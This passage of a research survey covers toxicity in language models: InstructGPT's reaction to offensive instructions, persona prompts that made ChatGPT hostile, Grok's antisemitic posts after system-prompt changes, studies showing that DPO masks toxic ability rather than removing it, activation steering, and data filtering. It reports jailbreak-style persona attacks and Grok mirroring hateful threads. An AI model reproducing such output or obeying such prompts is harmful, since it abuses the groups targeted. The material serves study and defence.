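| Respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the instruction asked for respectful text. With no instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when the instruction asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was clearly more toxic. Asking for respectful text hardly changed GPT-3's toxicity. Switching from the respectful instruction to the offensive one raised GPT-3's toxicity score by 0.05 and InstructGPT's by 0.20.

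Preference training had therefore made the model follow instructions more closely without making it less toxic. This happened because the contractors were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first during training, so a response that did what the user asked earned a high reward even if the request was unpleasant. The paper calls this compliance perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

The effect of the offensive instruction also depended on model size. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.263 under it, barely above the 0.250 of a GPT-3 of the same size. The 6-billion-parameter version scored 0.512, compared with 0.261 for the GPT-3 of that size. The smallest model became less toxic when asked to be respectful, so it could follow an instruction about tone, but it did not follow the offensive one.

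These scores are not comparable with the toxicity probabilities of 2020. The researchers spread their prompts evenly over the toxicity scale, which raises the average, and generated a single continuation for each by always taking the most probable token. They also had people rate continuations of 1,729 prompts, generated both with the respectful instruction and with no instruction. The ratings confirmed that InstructGPT's advantage depended on the instruction. The raters did not see the offensive condition, so the evidence for the reversal comes only from Perspective API. But classifier error is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.40 when the model was instructed to use offensive language.

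Raters found the model trained only on sample answers the least toxic of the three. They also liked its continuations least and found them the least connected to the prompt, possibly because many were very short or broken.

### Personas

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022, declined many requests for hurtful text. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) found that giving the model a persona could undo much of this restraint. They used the system prompt to tell the March 2023 version to speak exactly like one of 90 personas, which included politicians, athletes, ordinary names and types such as "a good person" and "a bad person". They then asked it to say something, usually something bad, about a country, religion, profession or other subject, and recorded the highest toxicity score among five answers.

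The average toxicity score was 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 for "a good person" and 0.62 for "a bad person". The highest average among the simple personas was nearly six times the score with no persona. When asked outright for something toxic, ChatGPT complied 13% of the time by default and 96% of the time as "a bad person". Many of the hostile answers relied on stereotypes about the group in question.

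Scores for famous people varied more, with dictators averaging 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15. These scores depended heavily on the question, which usually invited a negative answer. When the same personas continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts instead, dictators averaged 0.16, not far above the 0.09 for ChatGPT with no persona. "A nasty person" still reached 0.53 on that task. A named character seems to make the model hostile mainly when the user also asks for hostility, while a description such as "nasty" is itself a request for it.

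A persona affects a model's tone even if the prompt doesn't mention insults. The model infers from its training text how such a character would talk, and follows the prompt by writing that way. Developers have trained later models further against this, so the figures describe an early chatbot. However, a mistake in a company's system prompt still affects every user at once.

### Grok in July 2025

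Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts publicly on the social network X. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July Grok made a series of antisemitic posts. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025), Grok also called for the return of Adolf Hitler and threatened Turkey's president.

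xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). On 12 July the company published a longer explanation through Grok's own account. In *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, Ha (2025) judged it to be an official statement rather than something the chatbot had generated.

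The statement blamed an update to the software that feeds Grok its input, not the language model itself. As KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes it, the update was active for 16 hours and contained outdated code that made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering. xAI said it had tested the instructions piece by piece and identified three harmful lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They told Grok:

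- to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people;
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply;
- to reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

Grok's input includes the earlier posts in a thread, so an instruction to reflect their tone is in effect an instruction to answer a hateful thread with more hate. xAI said that Grok had prioritized matching the thread over responding responsibly or refusing, and that trying to be engaging had sometimes led it to ignore its "core values". In a post quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

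This fits the InstructGPT results. GPT-2 copied swear words from its prompts only weakly, but a model that follows instructions well will copy the user's tone much more thoroughly when instructed to. If xAI's account is right, the same language model behaved acceptably before the update and abusively while it was in effect, and the only difference was the text around the user's post.

That account comes from the company responsible, and it gives no results from the tests. The three lines also omit the published sentence about politically incorrect claims, although one is close to it in meaning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much each instruction contributed. xAI said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system. In August 2026, Grok's output attributed another set of offensive posts to prompt injection, the planting of hidden instructions in its input, according to IBTimes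 UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

### What developers report in 2026

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing and risks, with most major models. The tests in these cards measure whether a model will produce hateful or harassing text when a user tries to obtain it, not how often a harmless opening leads to such text. By the time it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI considered its standard set of test requests nearly useless for tracking progress because recent models handled almost all of them correctly. It now also reports results on harder prompts.

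The card for GPT-5.5 gives these scores on the harder prompts, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |

OpenAI traced the fall in the last hate score to requests to translate text containing hateful content. Its rules allow such translations, so the grader had counted acceptable answers as failures.

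OpenAI often changes its tests. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it merged hate and harassment into one test because they overlapped, and found no significant difference from the previous model. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, all the hate scores lie between 0.965 and 1.000. OpenAI warns that changes to its policies, graders and prompts make scores from different cards hard to compare, so these scores don't establish that the failures of earlier models almost vanished within months. Scores within the August table can be compared, and GPT-5.6 performed about as well on hate as the model it replaced.

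Anthropic likewise reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 responded much like its predecessors to prompts that test how well it follows the usage policy and handles bias. On these measures, the leading models now change little between releases.

### A default tone

A chatbot can also fail by being too pleasant. A novelist may want a cruel character, and a student may want to hear what is wrong with an essay. Tests for hate and harassment do not measure whether a model can meet such requests.

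Preference training could easily produce this failure. In InstructGPT, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose people choose the kinder of two book reviews 51% of the time, whatever the user asked for. The difference in reward is then ln(0.51 / 0.49), or 0.04. People liked InstructGPT's answers best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02. With β = 0.02, the formula for the best balance multiplies the odds of the kinder review by e^(0.04 / 0.02), or 7.4. A model that obeyed a request for a harsh review 90% of the time before this training would do so only 55% of the time afterward.

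Real training stops well before that point, and an attentive rater would reward harshness when the user had asked for it. Still, the calculation shows how a preference too slight for any rater to notice could become a consistent tendency in a model's answers. Such a tendency would help explain why GPT-4 gave reassuring answers to negative questions and why sarcastic chatbots gradually returned to their usual tone. Neither result proves that preference training was the cause, because developers also shape tone through sample answers and system prompts, and long conversations weaken instructions of every kind.

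## 2023 to 2026: finding and changing toxicity inside the model

Preference training makes toxic text rarer, but a low toxicity score doesn't show whether a model can no longer write such text or just does so less often. To find out, researchers have examined the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with DPO left the weights almost unchanged, and in one small model a minor edit brought the toxicity back. Activation steering, which changes the activations during generation, can reduce toxicity without any training, but on instruction-tuned models a written request usually works better.

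### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied the medium-sized GPT-2. For each token, this model keeps a running list of 1,024 numbers, the residual stream, and each of its 24 layers adds something to the list. Part of every layer is a feed-forward network with 4,096 neurons. A neuron reads the list, computes a single number (its activation) and uses it to scale a fixed vector of its own, which is another list of 1,024 numbers. The network adds up the results:

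contribution to the residual stream = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

The activations m depend on the text, while the vectors v are fixed weights. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by how well the list matches that token's vector. A neuron whose vector resembles those of swear words therefore makes swearing more likely when it is active.

To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the residual stream after the last layer. They used about 560,000 labelled online comments, and the probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights define a direction that separates toxic text from harmless text. They then picked the 128 neurons whose vectors aligned most closely with this direction. Several of these vectors promoted swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

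They tested the vectors on the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, subtracting one vector at a time from the residual stream at the last layer. Subtracting a single neuron's vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. The vectors therefore influence what the model writes. But subtracting a vector at the last layer changes the token scores almost directly, so part of the effect may resemble that of a word filter.

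### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs they made from Wikipedia sentences. Each pair contained a preferred, harmless continuation from plain GPT-2 and a rejected, toxic one from PPLM, steered by the probe. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

The weights barely changed, and each had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic vectors were still in place, but their neurons had become less active. Small changes in many earlier neurons had added up and shifted the residual stream away from the values that activate the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's KL penalty kept the changes small.

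Before training, the coarse word was the model's most likely next word for the prompt about the woman who is "full of" something. After training, "it" was the most likely and the coarse word ranked third.

Fine-tuning often moves weights only slightly, so nearly unchanged weights are weak evidence on their own that the model kept its ability to write toxic text. Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence by undoing the effect of the training. They made a small edit that let a few toxic neurons activate more easily, and the toxicity score returned to its original level without a rise in perplexity. Such a small edit could not have restored the toxicity so easily if the model had lost that ability.

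### How much the toxic neurons explain

The reversal shows that active toxic neurons are enough to produce toxic text, but not that reducing their activity was the main way DPO reduced toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models using activation patching. They set the activations of the original model's toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left everything else alone. If those neurons were the whole explanation, toxicity would fall as far as it does with DPO.

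It fell much less. The table gives average scores from the classifier Detoxify on the same 1,199 prompts, with the 256 most toxic neurons patched.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
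| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |

Under a stricter definition, which counts a neuron as toxic only if its vector promotes recognisably toxic words, toxic neurons account for even less of the effect: 20% in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models.

According to Yang and colleagues, DPO works by slightly shifting nearly all the neurons. After training, 52% to 58% of the neurons in each model pushed the residual stream less in the toxic direction, and the rest pushed it more. These shifts partly cancel, leaving a net reduction in toxicity. The neurons that pushed less fall into four groups, by whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and further in two of the models.

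Together, the four groups contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction and none that moved the other way, so they could be expected to match or beat DPO. That last result confirms that the change is widely spread, but it does not identify which neurons are necessary.

The two accounts also agree more than the dispute suggests. Lee and colleagues had already described many small changes in earlier layers. The patching experiment mainly refutes the final step of their explanation, that those changes work by silencing a few toxic neurons. Both teams found the original vectors almost unchanged after DPO, and Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that training only masks the harmful ability.

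### Steering with a difference of means

If toxicity corresponds to a direction in the activations, a program can push the model along it without any training. The simplest version of activation steering works like this:

1. Run two sets of texts through the model, one with the attribute and one without, and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Average the activations of each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector.
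3. During generation, add a multiple of the steering vector to the activations at that layer. The multiple, α, is the control strength, and a negative α steers the opposite way.

For example, in an invented model whose residual stream has only two numbers, two toxic texts give activations of (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). Two harmless texts give (0, 2) and (2, 4), which average (1, 3). The steering vector from toxic to harmless is the harmless average minus the toxic one, (1, 3) − (3, 2) = (−2, 1).

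Now suppose the model is continuing "Honestly, you are an", the only possible next words are "idiot" and "angel", and its last-layer activations are (3, 1). The two numbers are the scores for "idiot" and "angel", in that order. The last column of the table gives the probability of "idiot" after softmax.

| Control strength α | Activations | Probability of "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 0.88 |
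| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 0.62 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.27 |
| 3 | (−3, 4) | 0.001 |

At a strength of 3, the insult has almost disappeared, but the activations are far from those of any of the four texts. A real model usually has more layers after the steered one, and those layers were trained only on activations from ordinary text, so strong steering can make the model produce nonsense.

The steering vector also contains every other average difference between the two sets. If the toxic texts were mostly about football, steering away from toxicity would also steer away from football. Using pairs of texts with the same content reduces this problem.

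Unlike PPLM's adjustments, a steering vector needs calculating only once.

### Activation addition

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the two sets of texts with a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Its method, activation addition, subtracts the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other, then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. Given the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

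The toxicity test used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the sentiment test, the model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment.

| Model | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Negative reviews turned positive | Perplexity | Positive reviews turned negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.134 | 8.9 | 44.5% | 9.4 | 17.5% | 9.0 |
| OPT-6.7B, steered | 0.112 | 13.8 | 56.4% | 21.0 | 43.2% | 24.2 |
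| Llama-3-8B | 0.114 | 6.3 | 41.7% | 6.1 | 13.8% | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, steered | 0.108 | 6.7 | 66.9% | 15.2 | 26.8% | 8.6 |

The effect on toxicity was small, especially for Llama. Sentiment changed more, but perplexity rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its original level. Relevance to the review also fell most for Llama's 66.9% result, from 0.426 to 0.275.

Turner and colleagues describe their 66.9% success rate at turning negative reviews positive as the best yet, ahead of PREADD's 62.4%. They copied PREADD's figure from Pei and colleagues, whose unsteered OPT succeeded only 14.1% of the time. In their own test, unsteered OPT succeeded 44.5% of the time, and using the earlier settings did not remove the discrepancy. PREADD therefore gained 48 percentage points over its baseline, while their method, activation addition, gained 12 on OPT and 25 on Llama. Their comparison with a written instruction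 has the same flaw, because the copied figure for the instruction is lower than the rate they measured for OPT with no instruction.

### Steering compared with a written request

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison. It tested instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to answer an ordinary request and work the concept into its answer. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to mention the concept. The steering methods learned from 144 example texts per concept. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

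A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, answering the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1), or 1.2, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero.

Prompting averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, scored 0.615. The best steering method was Wu and colleagues' own ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by training and scored 0.543. Difference-of-means steering averaged only 0.239, yet the difference of means was excellent at detecting concepts. Given one text with a concept and one without, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time. So a direction that reliably detects a concept may still be poor at producing it.

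Sparse autoencoders scored even lower, at 0.165. These networks break activations down into thousands of features, ideally with one meaning each. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features had poor labels. They matched features to the tags people give their posts on question-and-answer forums, tuned the strength for each feature, and came close to LoRA's score but not to prompting's. They also kept only the features most likely to steer well, so their result doesn't show how well the method would work for an arbitrary concept.

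AxBench did not test toxicity or sentiment. Its models had been trained to follow instructions, which favours prompting, and their task was to add something to a text rather than keep something out. Asking a base model to avoid toxicity can make its text more toxic, as happened with OPT. The case for steering is therefore stronger for base models and for attributes that prompting fails to control.

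### Choosing attention heads by their estimated effect

Steering can also target smaller parts of a model. Each layer's attention is divided into heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in different ways. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has about 1,000 heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), steers the heads whose activations best predict the attribute. But a head that responds to the subject of immigration may predict toxicity because so much abuse is about immigrants, even if changing that head wouldn't make any text less abusive.

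*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects heads by their probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that a text would be toxic with the head active and harmless without it. If 30 of 100 texts would be toxic only with the head active, 10 would be toxic either way and 60 would be harmless either way, the probability is 0.30. *CausalDetox* estimates a lower bound on this probability for each head from recorded activations, using a second network to account for influences that many heads share, such as topic. The estimate assumes, among other things, that toxicity depends linearly on the activations.

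They then steer the highest-ranked heads with

new activation = old activation + α × σ × v

where v is the average difference between harmless and toxic versions of the same sentences, and σ is the spread of the head's activations in that direction.

Wang and colleagues compared CausalDetox with ITI on four models and three datasets. CausalDetox had the lowest average toxicity in all 12 combinations, 10% to 49% below the unsteered model. Its lead over ITI was only 0.01 to 0.05 on Detoxify's 0-to-1 scale. At these settings, perplexity rose by at most 1.5. Fluency, which a language model rated from 0 to 2, rose in some cases and fell in others, by no more than about a quarter of a point.

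Stronger settings caused attribute collapse. These results are from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with harmless versions written by people:

| Model | Heads steered | Strength α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | – | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| | 5 | 5 | 0.248 | 10.5 | 1.70 |
| | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |
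| Llama-3-8B | none | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| | 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The text with the lowest toxicity scores was barely readable. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Steering 5 heads in Mistral at a strength of 5 gave a toxicity of 0.248, but steering 10 heads at the same strength gave 0.306, almost the same as no steering.

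The best evidence for the selection method comes from an experiment without steering. Wang and colleagues switched off the 36 highest-ranked heads in Llama, and toxicity on another dataset fell from 0.250 to 0.209 while perplexity rose from 13.0 to 16.1. Switching off the 36 heads that ITI would choose lowered toxicity only to 0.239 and raised perplexity to 30.5. The estimates seem to identify heads that contribute to toxic text, though the reduction is modest.

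The human evaluation is weak. Two of the paper's authors rated the outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 24.0% toxic without steering, 20.3% with ITI and 18.4% with CausalDetox, a difference of about one text between the two methods. Steering also roughly doubled response time and lowered each model's score on a test of school mathematics by 3 to 6 percentage points.

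### Different vectors for different texts

A single vector treats all toxicity alike, even though threats and sneers are very different. Yang and colleagues found signs of such differences in GPT-2, where a neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried building a new vector for each prompt from the 256 most similar pairs of sentences, which lowered Llama's toxicity slightly further, from 0.183 to 0.173. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the pairs so that the toxic and harmless sentences no longer matched. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) also allows for several kinds of toxicity and reports relative reductions of up to 43%, with no loss on tests of general language ability.

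Another approach is to steer the model only when the text requires it. *GAPS* (2026) reports that Gemma-3 4B kept more of its general knowledge this way than under constant steering that reduced toxicity equally. The smaller Qwen-3 1.7B kept about the same amount with either method.

### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning can change a chatbot's tone as a side effect. Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. To reduce a trait, developers can subtract its vector during generation. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

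*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this second use on three models, fine-tuning them on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts). Without protection, scores for the trait rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest protection limited the change in tone but did not prevent it, and sycophancy scores ended at 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, 60% for Qwen2.5-7B and 76% for Qwen2.5-14B.

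It also changed behaviour that the vectors were not meant to affect. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made Qwen2.5-7B comply with 72% of a set of harmful requests, and adding the hallucination vector cut compliance to 4%, although the model still hallucinated a great deal. The sycophancy vector had small effects in both directions. In Llama, for example, it raised compliance from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

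Developers can also use trait vectors to monitor a model, by measuring how far its activations lie in the trait's direction. However, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait differently when a prompt has given it a persona. A vector taken from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable just when the prompt has changed the model's tone.

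### Small and larger models

Lee and colleagues reversed DPO only in GPT-2 Medium, which has fewer than 400 million parameters. The finding that DPO hardly changes the weights has broader support, since Yang and colleagues replicated it on three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the steering results come from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

Evidence from models above that size is thin. Wang and colleagues present a test on Vicuna-13B as confirmation that CausalDetox works on larger models, but toxicity was 0.213 without steering and between 0.204 and 0.215 with it. Their table also labels the method as ITI rather than CausalDetox. The largest model in any of these experiments is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and protection against sycophancy worked less well on it than on the 7-billion version. This may be partly because Tang and colleagues had not searched for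 the best layer to steer in the larger model.

AxBench offers limited evidence that prompting's advantage over difference-of-means steering grows with model size. Between the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while the score for steering stayed at 0.24. Larger models follow instructions better, which doesn't help a method that bypasses the instructions.

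## 2023 to 2026: whether to remove toxic text from training data

Preference training appears to suppress a model's ability to write toxic text without eliminating it. An alternative is to remove toxic documents before training, because a model cannot easily imitate text it was not trained on. The argument for keeping some of them is that a model needs examples to recognise toxicity, and may be easier to steer away from toxicity if it represents it clearly. Experiments show that filtering makes a base model less toxic, but also that some small models responded better to later detoxification if they had been trained on toxic text.

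### Filters of different strengths

Welbl and colleagues showed in 2021 that filtering lowers toxicity but also makes the model somewhat worse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured that decline in more detail as part of a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. They also tried a word list, which removed every document containing a listed word, and an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

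They measured toxic generation with RealToxicityPrompts and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. They measured toxicity identification by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples and testing how well it distinguished toxic texts from harmless ones. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered text.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
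|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | 0.50 | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0.42 | – | – | – |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 0.35 | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 0.30 | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 0.20 | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Containing a listed word | 79% | 0.32 | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but reduced the model's ability to identify toxicity by about 5%. Most of that drop came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. On its hardest part, the model's chance of ranking a toxic text above a harmless one fell from 84% to 76%. On the two other collections, the drop was less than two percentage points. A filtered model can apparently learn to recognise most toxicity later from labelled examples, but has more trouble with the difficult cases.

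The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, which could harm a model whatever the text contained. A separate quality filter, which kept documents resembling Wikipedia and books, discarded more than half of C4, yet identification improved by 1.8%. This suggests that the loss of text is not the whole explanation. The quality filter also raised toxic generation by 9.6%, possibly because books contain a lot of swearing and sex.

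Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize a model's ability to identify toxic text, since other methods can suppress toxic output after training. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text.

### Adding posts from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues did test this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of C4 and added text from 4chan, a forum notorious for racist and obscene posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained two models for each mixture.

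They expected toxic text to help because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, between its direction and any other concept's. If toxicity's entanglement is 0.8, steering the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also move them 8 units along another concept's direction and disturb something unrelated.

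They first trained a toy model with N = 12 features in M = 4 dimensions. Geometry sets a limit on how well the features can spread out, and at least one must have an entanglement of

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)) = √(8 / 44) = 0.43

or more. In practice the common features averaged about 0.8. A rare feature was more entangled than that, and its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it.

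Li and colleagues measured how separable toxicity was in Olmo-1B by training a probe on each of its 384 attention heads. The probes classified texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, many of them hostile without being rude. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, the probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). Li and colleagues put more weight on the best heads, because steering uses only those, and more heads reached high accuracy in the model trained on 4chan text.

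They then steered 30 heads in each model at three strengths and had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text, the best mixture for steering. Toxicity is the Perspective API score, from 0 to 100. A lower loss means the model predicts ordinary web text better.

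| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

### How far the advantage goes

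Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the other model on both tests. Its advantage depends entirely on steering, which anyone can leave out if the developer publishes the weights.

With steering, the 4chan model scores lower for toxicity than the C4 model at every strength, but the same strength also raises its loss more, so it is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still much less toxic, scoring 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the C4 model scores 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same settings give 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the C4 model, and the 4chan model has an advantage only under weak steering. RealToxicityPrompts is probably the more independent test, because ToxiGen also supplied the texts for the probes.

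The same weakness affects a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts that a search program optimises to make a model produce harmful text. Under strong steering, the jailbreaks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests to the 4chan model and 46% to the C4 model. This difference could be due to chance, and strong steering had also raised the 4chan model's loss much more than the C4 model's.

The result for DPO is more convincing. After the same preference training, the C4 model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 4chan model scored 13.0, at almost equal loss (2.71 and 2.73). On ToxiGen they scored 38.9 and 27.5. Supervised fine-tuning on sample answers showed the same pattern, but the differences were only about two points.

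It is less clear that the model benefited from a better understanding of toxicity. 4chan posts differ from typical web pages in much more than their insults, so the model may have learned the forum's style as a whole, which training on polite answers could then suppress. A comparison model trained on harmless forum posts would help separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report one. Their separability result also compares only the two extremes, 0% and 25%, although steering worked best at 10%.

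Before steering, adding 4chan text hardly changed the models' general ability. The average over eight standard tests was 52% for the C4 model and 51% for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. On the broader test MMLU, all the models scored between 31% and 33%, where guessing would score 25%. Because the models are this weak, these results cannot show whether toxic text helps or harms advanced abilities.

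The models in Li and colleagues' experiment are too small to settle whether developers should filter, although Li and colleagues call the experiment a definitive answer. A larger model has more dimensions, so toxicity might be less entangled to begin with, and it is trained on far more text. The best mixture contained about 2 billion tokens from 4chan, which would be 0.02% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. If the number of toxic examples matters more than their share, a large filtered collection may already contain enough. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share by experiment.

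### Training only on safe text

Two other experiments used 30 times as much text, though the models were not much larger. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rated the safety of each document and compared several ways of handling the unsafe ones. All the models then had the same safety training, after which they refused nearly all harmful requests. The differences appeared only after a further round of training on school mathematics, which weakened the refusals:

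| Training data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts explaining why something is harmful | 20.0% |

Removing the unsafe text made the model slightly worse than leaving it in. This does not contradict the results of Longpre and colleagues, because answering a request for hacking instructions is different from continuing a sentence with an insult. Filtering may reduce insults but still leave a model poorly prepared to refuse harmful requests.

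A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when the rewritten texts and refusals entered the training data. With ordinary sampling, the base models that first saw them after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the one that never saw them was the least safe.

This experiment also tests whether a model is safer when it separates harmful from harmless text more clearly. The separation was clearest in the models that had seen the additions from the start, especially when harmful passages carried a warning tag. These models were not the safest with ordinary sampling, but they were with a search that generates several continuations in parallel and drops those after which the model predicts the warning tag. A clear representation of harm seems to help mainly when a later method uses it, as in the 4chan experiment.

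### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting is a compromise that keeps the information in a document and removes the abuse. Maini and colleagues, for example, turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite part of the same 4chan collection that Li and colleagues had added. The rewritten posts had lower toxicity scores than conversations that Gemini generated from scratch.

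Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, studied how such rewriting affects a model that trains on the result. They rewrote hate speech from DynaHate as follows:

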